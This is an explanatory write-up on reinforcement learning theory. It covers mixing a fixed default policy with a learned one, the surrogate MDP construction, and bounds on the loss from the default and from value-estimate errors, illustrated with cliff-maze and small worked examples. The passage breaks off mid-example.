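# Mixing a default policy with an approximately optimal one in reinforcement learning: the trade-off between bias and sensitivity to errors

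## Background: acting on an imperfect value estimate with a default to fall back on

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Many agents estimate how much reward they can still expect from each situation and take whichever action looks best by that estimate. The estimate is nearly always wrong somewhere, and the agent may act on its errors. One remedy is to leave some decisions to a default policy, a rule for acting that the designer fixes in advance and that ignores the estimate. The default usually does less well than a good learned policy, so using it lowers the reward even when the estimate is exact, but errors in the estimate don't affect the decisions it makes. *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (Shani, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) states this trade-off as a theorem, with one term for the reward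 lost by using the default and another for the damage that errors can still do.

### States, actions and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

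A small grid maze will serve as a running example. The agent starts in one bottom corner and has to reach the other, and a cliff fills the squares between the two. Each square is a state, and the actions are steps up, down, left and right. In the version that Shani and colleagues used, reaching the goal gives a reward of +1, while falling off the cliff gives −1 and ends the attempt. The shortest path runs along the edge of the cliff.

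The discount factor makes the length of the path matter, because a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that with γ = 0.99, a goal reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at a distance of 15 steps and 0.84 at 17. Walking one row further from the cliff adds two steps, one up and one down. Caution therefore reduces the return only slightly in this maze, but an agent that never makes a wrong move should still walk along the edge.

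A policy π assigns each state either an action or a probability for each action. Its value function v^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows π from then on. The action-value function q^π(s,a) is the same quantity for an agent that first takes action a and then follows π. The best achievable value function is v*.

Two operators connect the value of a state with the values of the states that come after it. Each takes any guess v at the values and returns a new one:

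(T^π v)(s) = the average, over the actions a that π may take in s, of r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

(T v)(s) = the maximum, over all actions a, of r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

These are the Bellman operators, named after Richard Bellman. The first computes the value of following the policy π for one step, and the second computes the value of taking the best action for one step. Both use v for the value of everything after that step. The value function v^π is the only function that T^π leaves unchanged, and v* is the only one for T.

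A policy is greedy with respect to v if, in every state, it picks an action that attains the maximum in the second formula. A policy that is greedy with respect to v* is optimal, which is why much of reinforcement learning consists of estimating v* or the matching action values.

The theory measures an estimate's error in the maximum norm, where ‖v − w‖ is the largest gap between v(s) and w(s) over all states. Applying either Bellman operator to two value functions multiplies the distance between them by at most γ. Repeated application therefore moves any starting guess towards the correct values, though slowly when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, it takes about 230 applications to guarantee a tenfold reduction in the largest error. Because the norm counts only the largest gap, an estimate that is exact in 999 states and off by 1 in the thousandth has the same value error, written δ, as an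 estimate that is off by 1 everywhere.

### How errors in the estimate turn into bad actions

An error does harm only when it changes which action looks best. Adding 5 to every value leaves the best-looking action the same. But the edge path and the detour have true values of 0.86 and 0.84, so errors of slightly more than 0.01 in opposite directions can reverse their order.

Greedy choice also tends to select overestimated actions, because the maximum over several noisy estimates is likely to be one that noise has pushed up. Murphy illustrates this with a small problem. From the first state, a step right ends the episode with reward 0. A step left leads to a second state with many actions, whose rewards scatter widely around an average of −0.1. Going left is a mistake, but in any small sample a few of those actions look good by luck, and the maximum picks them out. Sutton and Barto (2018),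 in *Reinforcement Learning*, averaged 10,000 runs of a standard learning algorithm on this problem. The algorithm strongly favoured the left step early on, and even at the end of training it went left about 5% more often than is optimal.

With millions of states, the agent cannot store a separate value for each one and has to fit a function, typically a neural network. Murphy explains that the Bellman operators may then lose their shrinking property and the estimates can even diverge. More computation therefore does not reliably remove δ.

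### Mixing in a default

Let π0 be the default policy and α a probability. The mixture policy

(1 − α)π + απ0

follows π0 with probability α and the learned policy π with probability 1 − α, with a fresh draw at every step. The most familiar example is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the m available actions at random. That is the mixture policy with α = ε and a uniform random default. The random pick can land on the greedy action too, so the greedy action has probability 1 − ε + ε/m in total and every other action has ε/m. With four directions and ε = 0.1, these come to 92.5% and 2.5%.

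In the maze, the agent has a 2.5% chance of stepping off the cliff at each step along the edge. Over ten such steps, it falls with probability 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%. This lowers the value of the path from 0.86 without random steps to a little under 0.5, even before counting the time that harmless random steps waste. One row higher, a single random step cannot be fatal, so the detour keeps most of its value of 0.84 and is now the best path. The learned policy should therefore account for the default's actions if the default will sometimes act.

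A uniform random default is plainly not a safe one, and nothing in the definition of the mixture policy restricts π0 to safe rules. Shani and colleagues allow any policy at all. The safety of the default enters their theory as a quantity to measure, the one-step default loss:

L(s) = v*(s) − (T^π0 v*)(s)

This is what an agent loses by following the default once in state s and acting optimally ever after. Take the random default again. In the open part of the grid it wastes a step or two about half the time, and L(s) is about 0.01. On the edge, at a square with v* = 0.86, a quarter of its moves turn 0.86 into −1, and L(s) is about 0.47. The same rule is nearly harmless in one square and ruinous in the next. (The 2019 paper calls L(s) a Lipschitz constant, a name that usually means something else.)

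The choice of α trades bias against error sensitivity. Bias is the loss that the default causes even when the value estimate is exact, and it grows with α and with how badly the default performs in the states where it acts. Error sensitivity is the further loss due to errors in the estimate, and it shrinks as α grows because the learned policy makes fewer of the decisions. At α = 0 the agent has no bias but bears the full effect of estimation errors, while at α = 1 it always follows the default, so those errors don't affect its actions.

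### Mixing, averaging and switching

Besides random mixing, an agent can use a default through action averaging, which means executing a weighted average of the learned action and the default action. This works only when actions are numerical, such as steering angles or motor torques. Even then, averaging two safe actions can produce an unsafe one. Suppose a car has an obstacle straight ahead, and the learned policy steers hard left while the default steers hard right. Random mixing picks one of these actions, either of which avoids the obstacle, but an even average drives the car straight into it. In less extreme situations, averaging is smoother than mixing because the default adjusts every action slightly instead of replacing the learned action at random moments. Engineers who already have a working controller often use it this way.

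The third way is a switching rule, in which the current state or the value estimate determines whether the default takes over. Shani and colleagues let the mixing probability vary from state to state, as α(s), and a switching rule that depends only on the state is the special case in which α(s) is always 0 or 1. In the maze, such a rule could switch to a cautious default only on the squares next to the cliff. A rule that depends on the value estimate fits this scheme less well, because its decisions change with the estimate. An error in the estimate can then lead to the wrong choice of policy as well as the wrong choice of action.

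Switching also lets the default run for several steps in a row. Under random mixing with α = 0.1, a default that needs five consecutive steps to brake to a halt gets any given five with probability 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. A default that is safe when it runs without interruption may therefore be of little use one step at a time. This is partly why L(s), which evaluates a single default step followed by optimal play, is the right measure for mixing.

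### From exploration to fallback

The idea of mixing in a default policy grew out of exploration, where the default is random and serves to gather experience, not to guard against errors. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value may never find a better one, so designers make it try others. In the early 1990s the main algorithm for learning action values was Q-learning. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it moves its estimate for the action just taken towards r + γ max q(s′,b), where the maximum is over the next actions b. This target assumes that the agent acts greedily from s′ onwards, but an agent that keeps exploring does not always do so.

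John (1994), in *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal*, addressed this mismatch, as did Michael Littman and colleagues in 1997. Shani and colleagues credit both with versions of Q-learning that account for exploration. Sarsa, an algorithm from the same years, also accounts for it, by replacing the maximum in Q-learning's update with the value of the action the agent actually takes next, random or not.

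Sutton and Barto compared Sarsa with Q-learning on a cliff maze where each step gives a reward of −1 and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. With ε-greedy exploration at ε = 0.1, Q-learning found the correct values for the path along the edge but kept falling off. Sarsa learned the longer path through the upper part of the grid and collected more reward during training. If ε had gradually shrunk to zero, both would have ended up taking the path along the edge.

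The effect can also occur without a cliff. In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) built a problem with three states, two actions (l and r) and γ = 0.9. Without exploration, the best action in one of the states is r, worth 75.8 against 74.9 for l. When half of all actions are exploratory, l is better, worth 58.8 against 58.6 for r. These differences are small, but the authors had a more serious case in mind, a robot that learns in a dangerous place and should avoid areas where exploration is risky. They also proved that Sarsa reaches the optimal policy if exploration fades at a suitable rate. If exploration persists, the agent can keep adapting, but its actions never become optimal in the ordinary sense.

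Expected Sarsa tidied up the method. Sarsa's target depends on which action the agent happens to draw next, and that adds noise. But the agent's own probabilities are no secret to it, so it can average over them. For a mixture policy the target becomes

r + γ[(1 − α) max q(s′,b) + α Σ π0(b|s′) q(s′,b)]

van Seijen, Van Hasselt and colleagues (2009), in *A theoretical and empirical analysis of Expected Sarsa*, proved that this version converges under the same conditions as Sarsa, with less variance in its updates. In a deterministic environment the variance is zero.

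In Expected Sarsa the exploration still decays, so the default is temporary. Shani and colleagues kept α constant because, they said, designers usually find a decay schedule by trial and error and often have no good one. A constant α makes the default a permanent part of how the agent behaves. This raises the questions of what its drawbacks and benefits are, and whether something better than random noise could fill the role.

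### What each kind of evidence can show

The 2019 theorem holds for every MDP that meets its assumptions, but it gives only an upper bound on the loss, and the actual loss may be far smaller. It also takes the value error δ as given, so it does not establish whether letting a default act some of the time reduces δ. Shani and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove their version of the problem easier to solve than the original.

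Simulations can provide evidence about the loss in one environment at a time. In a small maze, the researcher knows the transition probabilities and can compute a learned policy's value almost exactly, and so measure the loss. Shani and colleagues did this over 2,000 runs per algorithm. In an Atari game or a simulated robot task, v* cannot be computed in practice, so researchers can only compare the methods' scores. A higher score may come from lower sensitivity to errors, faster learning or better data, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish these causes.

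Every experiment in the 2019 paper was a simulation. Hardware trials include effects that simulators omit or get wrong, such as friction, delays and faulty sensor readings. These effects are a main source of the value errors that a fallback is supposed to contain. But hardware trials are slow and expensive, and a few dozen runs without a crash are weak evidence about a failure that happens once in a thousand runs.

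## Proof: the best policy when the default will sometimes act

As in the cliff maze, the best policy to learn can depend on the default it is paired with. The α-optimal policy, written π_α, is the policy π that maximises the value of the mixture

(1−α)π + απ0

while π0 and α stay fixed. It is the best partner for the default and may be a mediocre policy on its own.

Pairing the default with the ordinary optimal policy instead can be a serious mistake. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) studies people who follow an algorithm's recommendations only some of the time, such as doctors choosing treatments. A doctor's usual practice is then the default, and α is the share of decisions that follow it. In one example, the usual practice leads to a reward of 1 per step forever. The optimal policy reaches the same reward through another state, which gives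 an extra reward of 0.1 on the way. But in that state, the usual practice takes an action that leads to −1 per step forever.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the default policy has a value of 98.01 and the optimal policy 98.11. If one decision in ten follows the default, recommending the optimal policy yields only about 80.5, far less than either policy alone. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet proved that for any α strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems where this loss is arbitrarily large.

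Finding π_α directly looks awkward because the learned policy affects where the default acts. For example, a policy that walks along the cliff gives a random default many chances to step off it. It is also not immediately obvious that a single policy can be the best one to mix with the default from every starting state. Shani and colleagues solved both problems by rewriting the task as an ordinary MDP.

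### Moving the default into the environment

Suppose that the agent merely announces an action. With probability 1−α the environment carries it out, and with probability α the environment ignores it and draws an action from π0 instead. This gives the surrogate decision process, which has the same states, actions and discount factor as the original but different rewards and transitions:

r_α(s,a) = (1−α) r(s,a) + α r^π0(s)

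P_α(s′|s,a) = (1−α) P(s′|s,a) + α P^π0(s′|s)

Here r^π0(s) is the average reward when π0 picks the action in s, and P^π0(s′|s) is the probability that π0's action leads to s′. A weighted average of two probability distributions is a probability distribution, so the surrogate is an MDP. With a random default, the surrogate of the cliff maze is a maze with slippery squares, where the agent sometimes moves in a direction it did not choose.

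Sutton and Barto's textbook already contained a special case of this approach, though Shani and colleagues described the approach as new to the best of their knowledge. In the chapter *Monte Carlo Methods*, Sutton and Barto imagine an environment that "repicks the action at random" with probability ε. They use it to find the best policy among those that give each of the m actions a probability of at least ε/m. The 2019 paper allows any default policy, not only a uniformly random one.

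More recently, *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) used the same kind of construction for noise in the actions of simulated robots. The transition probabilities can include this noise because it enters after the agent has chosen an action. But if the observations are noisy, the agent no longer knows which state it is in, and the task is no longer an MDP from its point of view. So the surrogate covers a default that overrides actions, and not a faulty sensor.

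### Why the two values are equal

A policy π has the same value in the surrogate as the mixture (1−α)π + απ0 has in the original problem (Lemma 1 of the 2019 paper).

To prove it, average the surrogate's rewards and transitions over the actions that π may take. The terms that come from π0 do not depend on the announced action, so averaging leaves them as they are:

r_α^π = (1−α) r^π + α r^π0

P_α^π = (1−α) P^π + α P^π0

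These are the average reward and the transition matrix of the mixture in the original problem. The value function of any policy solves v = r + γPv, where r and P are that policy's average reward and transition matrix. Since γ < 1, this equation has only one solution, v = (I − γP)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. The two cases have the same r and P, so they have the same value function.

Maximising the mixture's value therefore amounts to finding an optimal policy for the surrogate, which any method for solving MDPs can do.

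The argument relies on a fresh draw at every step. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet showed that the exact form of the randomness doesn't matter as long as the draws at different times are independent and the default has an average weight of α. They left open the case of dependent draws, such as a default that keeps control for five steps once it takes over, like the braking manoeuvre described earlier.

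### The optimal operator

The Bellman operators of the surrogate follow by substitution. For a fixed policy π and any guess v at the values,

T_α^π v = r_α^π + γP_α^π v = (1−α)(r^π + γP^π v) + α(r^π0 + γP^π0 v) = (1−α)T^π v + αT^π0 v

The optimal operator T_α takes the maximum of this expression over π. The second term does not contain π, so the maximum affects only the first:

T_α v = (1−α)T v + αT^π0 v

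This is the core of Proposition 2. The default policy chooses the next action with probability α, and otherwise the best action is taken. This separation depends on the default ignoring the announced action. Gaussian noise around the chosen action also has a surrogate, but its operator does not separate this way.

We now show that a best policy exists. Like any Bellman operator, T_α shrinks distances by a factor of γ, so it leaves exactly one value function, v_α, unchanged. Let π be a deterministic policy that chooses an action attaining the maximum in T_α v_α in each state. The operator for π also leaves v_α unchanged, so v_α is the value function of π.

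Any other policy π chooses actions that are no better than the deterministic policy's, so T_α^π v_α ≤ v_α in every state. Applying T_α^π repeatedly never raises the result, and the sequence converges to the value of π in the surrogate. That value is therefore no higher than v_α in any state. So the deterministic policy is the best policy to mix with the default from every starting state, which makes it the π_α in the definition. The mixture that the agent follows is still random wherever the default differs from π_α.

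Policies with a memory of past states and actions would not do better, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet proved for the mixture problem.

The last part of Proposition 2 is more surprising. The policy π_α is greedy with respect to v_α in the ordinary sense, using the original rewards and transitions. This holds for α < 1 because the policy that maximises (1−α)T^π v_α + αT^π0 v_α also maximises T^π v_α, since the second term is the same for all π and the factor 1−α is positive. When the agent picks an action, it can ignore the chance that the default will override it, because v_α already accounts for that chance. In the maze, v_α is low on the squares along the cliff because a random step there can be fatal, so an ordinary greedy choice leads the agent away from them.

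The argument fails at α = 1 because the default then makes every decision and, as Shani and colleagues point out, every policy is optimal.

### Using the default less often

Suppose that the agent has found π_α exactly and the designer then lowers the default's probability from α to some smaller β, without changing π_α. It isn't obvious that this helps, because π_α is the best partner for a default that acts with probability α. Proposition 3 shows that it never hurts. For α < 1 and β < α,

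v^π0 ≤ v_α ≤ v^((1−β)π_α + βπ0)

in every state. Unless the default is already optimal, each inequality is strict in at least one state.

The first inequality holds because π0 can be its own partner. Mixing π0 with itself gives π0, so mixing it with the best partner must do at least as well as π0 alone. The ordinary optimal policy has no such guarantee, which is why it could lose so much in the doctors' example.

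The second inequality needs a standard identity for the difference between the values of two policies ρ and π:

v^ρ − v^π = Σ γ^t (P^ρ)^t (T^ρ v^π − v^π), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The expression in brackets is the gain from following ρ for one step and π from then on. The sum adds these gains over the states that ρ visits, discounted as usual. The identity follows from subtracting v^π = T^π v^π from v^ρ = T^ρ v^ρ, adding and subtracting T^ρ v^π on the right, and solving for v^ρ − v^π.

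Now let ρ be the new mixture with probability β, and let v_α take the place of v^π. Because π_α is greedy with respect to v_α,

T^ρ v_α = (1−β)T v_α + βT^π0 v_α

And because T_α leaves v_α unchanged,

v_α = (1−α)T v_α + αT^π0 v_α

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

T^ρ v_α − v_α = (α−β)(T v_α − T^π0 v_α)

Each one-step gain is zero or positive because T uses the best action and T^π0 uses the default policy's action. The sum of these gains is therefore also zero or positive.

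If the gains are zero in every state, then T v_α = T^π0 v_α, and both must equal v_α. That makes v_α equal to v* and to v^π0 at the same time, so the default is optimal. Otherwise at least one state has a positive gain, and the new mixture is strictly better when it starts there. (The first inequality is strict for the same reason. If v^π0 equalled v_α, then T^π0 would leave v_α unchanged, and by the formula for v_α so would T.)

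Setting β = 0 removes the default. In the maze, the agent on the detour no longer wastes time on random steps, so it gets the full 0.84. It does not get the 0.86 of the edge path, because π_α still takes the detour. Shani and colleagues cite the result to justify the common practice of testing agents with less exploration than they had in training.

The same proof works if β varies from state to state but never exceeds α. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet reached a related conclusion by imagining an opponent who chooses the default's probability, up to α, in each state and at each time. The opponent does the most damage by always choosing α, and π_α is the best policy against this opponent. So a designer who knows only an upper limit on how often the default will act can safely plan for that limit.

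### The improvement need not be steady

Proposition 3 compares each smaller β only with α, not with the other smaller values. Shani and colleagues constructed an example in which lowering β from a positive value below α to zero makes the policy worse.

The example has three states. From s0, action a1 leads to s1 and action a2 leads to s2. State s1 is worth 0.8 whatever the agent does there. In s2, action a1 is worth 1 and a2 is worth 0. The default policy always picks a2.

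Let α = 0.25. In s2 the default throws away the reward a quarter of the time, so that state is worth 0.75, less than the 0.8 of s1. The α-optimal policy therefore picks a1 in s0 to reach s1. A quarter of the time, the default sends the agent to s2 anyway. The value of s0 is

γ(0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.75) = 0.7875γ

Keep this policy and lower the default's probability to β. The value becomes

γ[(1−β) × 0.8 + β(1−β)] = γ(1−β)(0.8 + β)

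This reaches its maximum of 0.81γ at exactly β = 0.1 and is 0.8γ at β = 0. Both values exceed 0.7875γ, as Proposition 3 requires.

π_α avoids s2 because the default makes mistakes there. At β = 0.1 those mistakes are rare and s2 is worth 0.9, so going to s1 is overcautious. The default always heads for s2, so it corrects that choice one time in ten. At β = 0, s2 is worth 1, but the agent never goes there because the default never acts.

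The loss disappears if the agent recomputes its policy whenever the probability that the default acts changes. When the default acts less than 20% of the time, s2 is worth more than 0.8, and the best policy to mix with the default picks a2 in s0.

| Probability of the default | Value of s0, keeping the policy for α = 0.25 | Value of s0, recomputing the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7875γ | 0.7875γ |
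| 0.20 | 0.80γ | 0.80γ |
| 0.10 | 0.81γ | 0.90γ |
| 0 | 0.80γ | γ |

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet proved that, in any MDP, the recomputed value never falls as the default's probability goes down. When the default acts less often, the learned policy can make up the difference by copying it in some of its own decisions. For example, if the default's probability drops from 0.25 to 0.1, a learned policy that copies the default in one sixth of its own decisions brings the total back to 0.25. Every mixture that was available before is therefore still available, so the best mixture can't be worse than it was.

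They also proved that the α-optimal policy changes only at a finite number of thresholds, such as the 20% in this example, and that the ordinary optimal policy remains the best one to mix with the default for all sufficiently small α. How small α must be depends on the problem. In a machine-maintenance problem with a default that never repairs anything, the ordinary optimal policy was still the best choice when the default made at most 12% of the decisions. At higher probabilities, using it lost up to 13.34% of the achievable return. In the doctors' example with a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is far below 1%.

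### Why keep the default at all?

These results seem to undermine the case for a permanent default. If the agent can compute exact values, the designer should set α to zero and let the agent recompute its policy, which then achieves v*. Even if the agent has to keep using π_α, switching the default off does at least as well as leaving it on.

Sometimes the designer cannot stop the default from acting, as when doctors are free to reject a recommendation. An agent that is still learning may also need random actions to gather experience, but only because its estimates are not yet exact. If an agent has finished learning and could run without its default, the remaining reason to keep the default is that the learned policy may be wrong.

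The proof of Proposition 3 shows where such errors matter. It uses the fact that π_α is greedy with respect to the exact v_α. For an arbitrary learned policy π whose mixture has the value function w, the same algebra gives a one-step gain of

(α−β)(T^π w − T^π0 w)

from lowering the default's probability to β. This is negative wherever the learned action is worse than the default's, and there the default is worth having. Shani and colleagues accordingly note that the improvement is not guaranteed until the estimated values have converged.

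Suppose that, in a square next to the goal, an error in the estimate makes the learned policy walk into a wall. The agent stays where it is and gets no reward, whereas the default would step onto the goal for a reward of 1. Without the default, the agent repeats the mistake forever and the square is worth 0. If the default acts with probability α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the square is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 0.92, so the default recovers most of the value lost to the error even though it acts only one time in ten. But the agent has no way to identify which estimates are wrong, so the default also interferes in squares where the learned policy is right. Whether the default is worth keeping depends on how large the errors are compared with the loss from that interference, and the loss bound includes both.

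## Proof: how much is lost to the default and how much to errors

An agent rarely knows v_α exactly. Suppose that it has an estimate v̂ with value error δ = ‖v_α − v̂‖, and that its learned policy π̂ is greedy with respect to v̂. It then acts with the mixture (1−α)π̂ + απ0. Theorem 4 of the 2019 paper limits how far this mixture can fall short of optimal play:

‖v* − v^((1−α)π̂ + απ0)‖ ≤ αL/(1−γ) + 2(1−α)γδ/(1−γ)

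The left side is the loss from the worst starting state. On the right, αL/(1−γ) bounds the bias, where L is the largest one-step default loss L(s) over all states, and 2(1−α)γδ/(1−γ) bounds the error sensitivity. At each step, the agent loses at most αL to the default and at most 2(1−α)γδ to errors. Both terms contain 1/(1−γ) because a discounted loss of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

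The error δ is measured against v_α, the value of the best mixture, not v*. An agent with δ = 0 has learned the best policy to mix with its default, so its only loss is the bias.

Shani and colleagues prove the theorem by inserting v_α between the two values on the left. By the triangle inequality, the loss is at most

‖v* − v_α‖ + ‖v_α − v^((1−α)π̂ + απ0)‖

The distance from v* to v_α does not depend on the estimate, so it is pure bias. The other distance is between two mixtures with the same default policy, so it can be positive only if the estimate has errors.

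### The default's expected shortfall

The definition L(s) = v*(s) − (T^π0 v*)(s) is easier to interpret in terms of actions. Let q*(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Then v*(s) is the largest of these action values, and (T^π0 v*)(s) is their average under the default's probabilities. So

L(s) = Σ π0(a|s) [v*(s) − q*(s,a)], summed over the actions a

The term in brackets is the shortfall of action a, which is zero if a is optimal and positive otherwise. L(s) is the default's average shortfall in state s. It is zero exactly when the default picks only optimal actions there.

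At the edge of the cliff, nearly all of the random default's L(s) comes from the one move that steps off. A default that picks a wrong action in every state can still have a small L if its mistakes can be undone with little loss of reward.

### Deriving the bias term

T leaves v* unchanged and T_α leaves v_α unchanged. Adding and subtracting T_α v* therefore gives

v* − v_α = (T v* − T_α v*) + (T_α v* − T_α v_α)

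Since T_α = (1−α)T + αT^π0, the difference T v* − T_α v* equals α(T v* − T^π0 v*), which is αL(s) in state s. And since T_α shrinks distances by a factor of γ, the difference T_α v* − T_α v_α is at most γ‖v* − v_α‖ in any state. Hence

‖v* − v_α‖ ≤ αL + γ‖v* − v_α‖

and solving for ‖v* − v_α‖ gives αL/(1−γ). If the mixing probability varies with the state, the same steps work with the maximum of α(s)L(s) in place of αL.

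The bound αL/(1−γ) is tight. Shani and colleagues show this with a problem that has one state and two actions, one giving a reward of 1 and the other 0. The optimal policy earns 1 per step. With a uniform random default, L is 1/2 and the best mixture earns 1 − α/2 per step. The loss is therefore (α/2)/(1−γ), which equals the bound.

### What the simulation lemma would give instead

A more general result was already available. For small α, the original problem and the surrogate decision process have similar rewards and transitions, and the simulation lemma of Kearns and Singh (2002) bounds how much a policy's value can differ between two such problems. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it with exact constants for rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest difference in a policy's average reward, and let ε_T be the largest difference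 in its next-state probabilities, adding up the absolute differences over all next states. Then the values differ by at most

ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²)

The surrogate hands a share α of every step to the default, so ε_R is at most α and ε_T at most 2α. Substituting these gives

α/(1−γ) + γα/(1−γ)² = α/(1−γ)²

For rewards up to R_max, this becomes αR_max/(1−γ)², the figure that Shani and colleagues cite for comparison. It has an extra factor of 1/(1−γ) and does not depend on the default policy.

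Lobel and Parr show that the lemma is very loose when γ is close to 1. Its usual proof lets a share of the probability go astray at every step and adds these shares up, so the total can exceed 1. They instead track how much the two distributions over states still overlap after t steps. For the surrogate, this overlap is at least (1−α)^t, which is the chance that the default has not acted yet. The resulting bound is

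1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2))

and they prove that it cannot be improved, even by a constant factor. The table compares the bounds at γ = 0.99 with rewards between 0 and 1, so that no value can exceed 100. For Theorem 4 it assumes L = 1, meaning that one default step costs at most as much as the reward from one perfect step.

| α | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr | Bias term of Theorem 4, L = 1 |
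|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 9.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50.3 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 91.7 | 10 |

With α = 0.1, the simulation lemma gives a bound ten times the largest possible loss. Lobel and Parr's bound is only slightly below that maximum of 100. A bound that depends only on α and γ must hold even for default policies whose first action forfeits all later reward. Theorem 4 gives a tighter bound because L excludes such policies.

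The advantage disappears if the default really is that bad. Suppose that a state gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent keeps choosing the right action, while the default's action gives no reward and leads to a state that never gives any. Then L = 100, the largest value it can have here, and the bias term at α = 0.1 is 1,000, the same as the simulation lemma's bound. The true loss is 91.7, which equals Lobel and Parr's bound. Theorem 4 overestimates the loss because it counts the loss of all future reward at every step, although this can happen only once. So the bias term is never looser than the original lemma's bound, but Lobel and Parr's bound can be tighter when the default's mistakes are irreversible.

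### The classical bound for greedy policies

The error term builds on an older result about agents without a default. If an estimate v̂ is within δ of v* in every state, the greedy policy for v̂ loses at most 2γδ/(1−γ). Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, brought the result to machine learning from a 1987 textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas and tightened it by a factor of γ. Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis derived it independently in 1996.

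The proof looks at the state z where the greedy policy loses most. Let a be an optimal action there and b the greedy one. Because b is greedy, it looks at least as good as a:

r(z,a) + γ Σ P(s′|z,a) v̂(s′) ≤ r(z,b) + γ Σ P(s′|z,b) v̂(s′)

The estimates are off by at most δ. Replacing v̂ by v* − δ on the left and by v* + δ on the right therefore keeps the inequality true, and rearranging it gives

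q*(z,a) − q*(z,b) ≤ 2γδ

So one greedy choice costs at most 2γδ. The 2 is there because the estimate may be too low after a and too high after b, and the γ because the errors concern values one step ahead. After taking b, the agent arrives in some other state, where its remaining loss is no larger than the loss at z. If ℓ is the loss at z, then

ℓ ≤ 2γδ + γℓ

and so ℓ ≤ 2γδ/(1−γ).

At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 198, so a 1% error in the value function can lead to a loss of up to 198%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives this example and calls the bound "pessimistic but finite". When rewards are never negative, no policy can lose more than 100% of the optimal value, so at this discount factor the bound guarantees nothing once the error exceeds about half a per cent of the largest value.

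The argument doesn't depend on averaging over next states. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) derives the same 2γδ/(1−γ) for agents that replace the average with a risk measure, for example to give more weight to bad outcomes.

Since δ is the distance to an unknown function, nobody can calculate it directly. Singh and Yee point to a substitute, which is how much the estimate changes when the Bellman operator is applied to it once. For a mixture the relevant operator is T_α, and

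‖v_α − v̂‖ ≤ ‖T_α v̂ − v̂‖/(1−γ)

This follows from the shrinking property in the same way as the bias term. A designer who knows the transition probabilities can compute the right side, but at γ = 0.99 it may be up to about 200 times as large as δ.

### Where the factor 1−α enters

The surrogate is an MDP, and π̂ is greedy in both the surrogate and the original problem. By the classical bound applied to the surrogate, the loss from errors is at most 2γδ/(1−γ). This bound is correct but doesn't account for the steps on which the default acts.

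To include them, let q_α(s,a) be the value of actually carrying out action a in state s and following the best mixture afterwards. In the surrogate the agent only announces a, which is worth

(1−α) q_α(s,a) + α (T^π0 v_α)(s)

The default's part is the same whatever the agent announces. If the agent announces b when a would have been best, it loses

(1−α)[q_α(s,a) − q_α(s,b)]

By Singh and Yee's argument, with v_α in place of v*, the bracket is at most 2γδ. The loss from each wrong choice is therefore at most 2(1−α)γδ, and dividing by 1−γ gives the error term of Theorem 4.

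Shani and colleagues take a slightly different route, which also applies to other restricted classes of policies. Their Proposition 13 bounds the loss from errors by γδD/(1−γ), where D measures how different the best policy in the class is from the one the agent follows. In each state, add up the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities, and let D be the largest of these sums. Two deterministic policies that choose different actions have D = 2, which gives the classical bound. If each is mixed with the same default, the default's contributions cancel:

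[(1−α)π_α + απ0] − [(1−α)π̂ + απ0] = (1−α)(π_α − π̂)

D is then at most 2(1−α). In the maze with α = 0.1, choosing a different direction lowers one probability by 0.9 and raises another by 0.9, so D is 1.8 instead of 2.

### A two-state example that meets the bound exactly

Shani and colleagues use a problem with two states, s0 and s1, and the same two actions in each to show that the error term is tight. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 1, action a1 gives a reward of 0.9 and leads to s1, while a2 gives a reward of −0.9 and leads to s0. The default policy picks each action half the time.

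Where the agent is makes no difference to what it can earn, so it should always choose a1. Without a default it earns 0.9 per step, and v* = 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 in both states. The action values are

q*(s,a1) = 0.9 + 0.9 × 9 = 9

q*(s,a2) = −0.9 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.2

The default's shortfall is zero half the time and 1.8 the other half, so L = 0.9.

If the default acts with probability α, the best mixture still pairs it with a1. The mixture takes a2 with probability α/2, and its average reward per step is

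0.9(1 − α/2) − 0.9(α/2) = 0.9(1−α)

This makes v_α = 9(1−α) in both states.

Now let the estimate be 1 too low in s1 and 1 too high in s0. (The 2019 paper writes the estimates as −δ and δ. These have to be offsets from v_α, because as absolute values they would usually be off by more than δ.) Using this estimate, the agent compares

a1: 0.9 + 0.9(v_α − 1) = 0.9v_α

a2: −0.9 + 0.9(v_α + 1) = 0.9v_α

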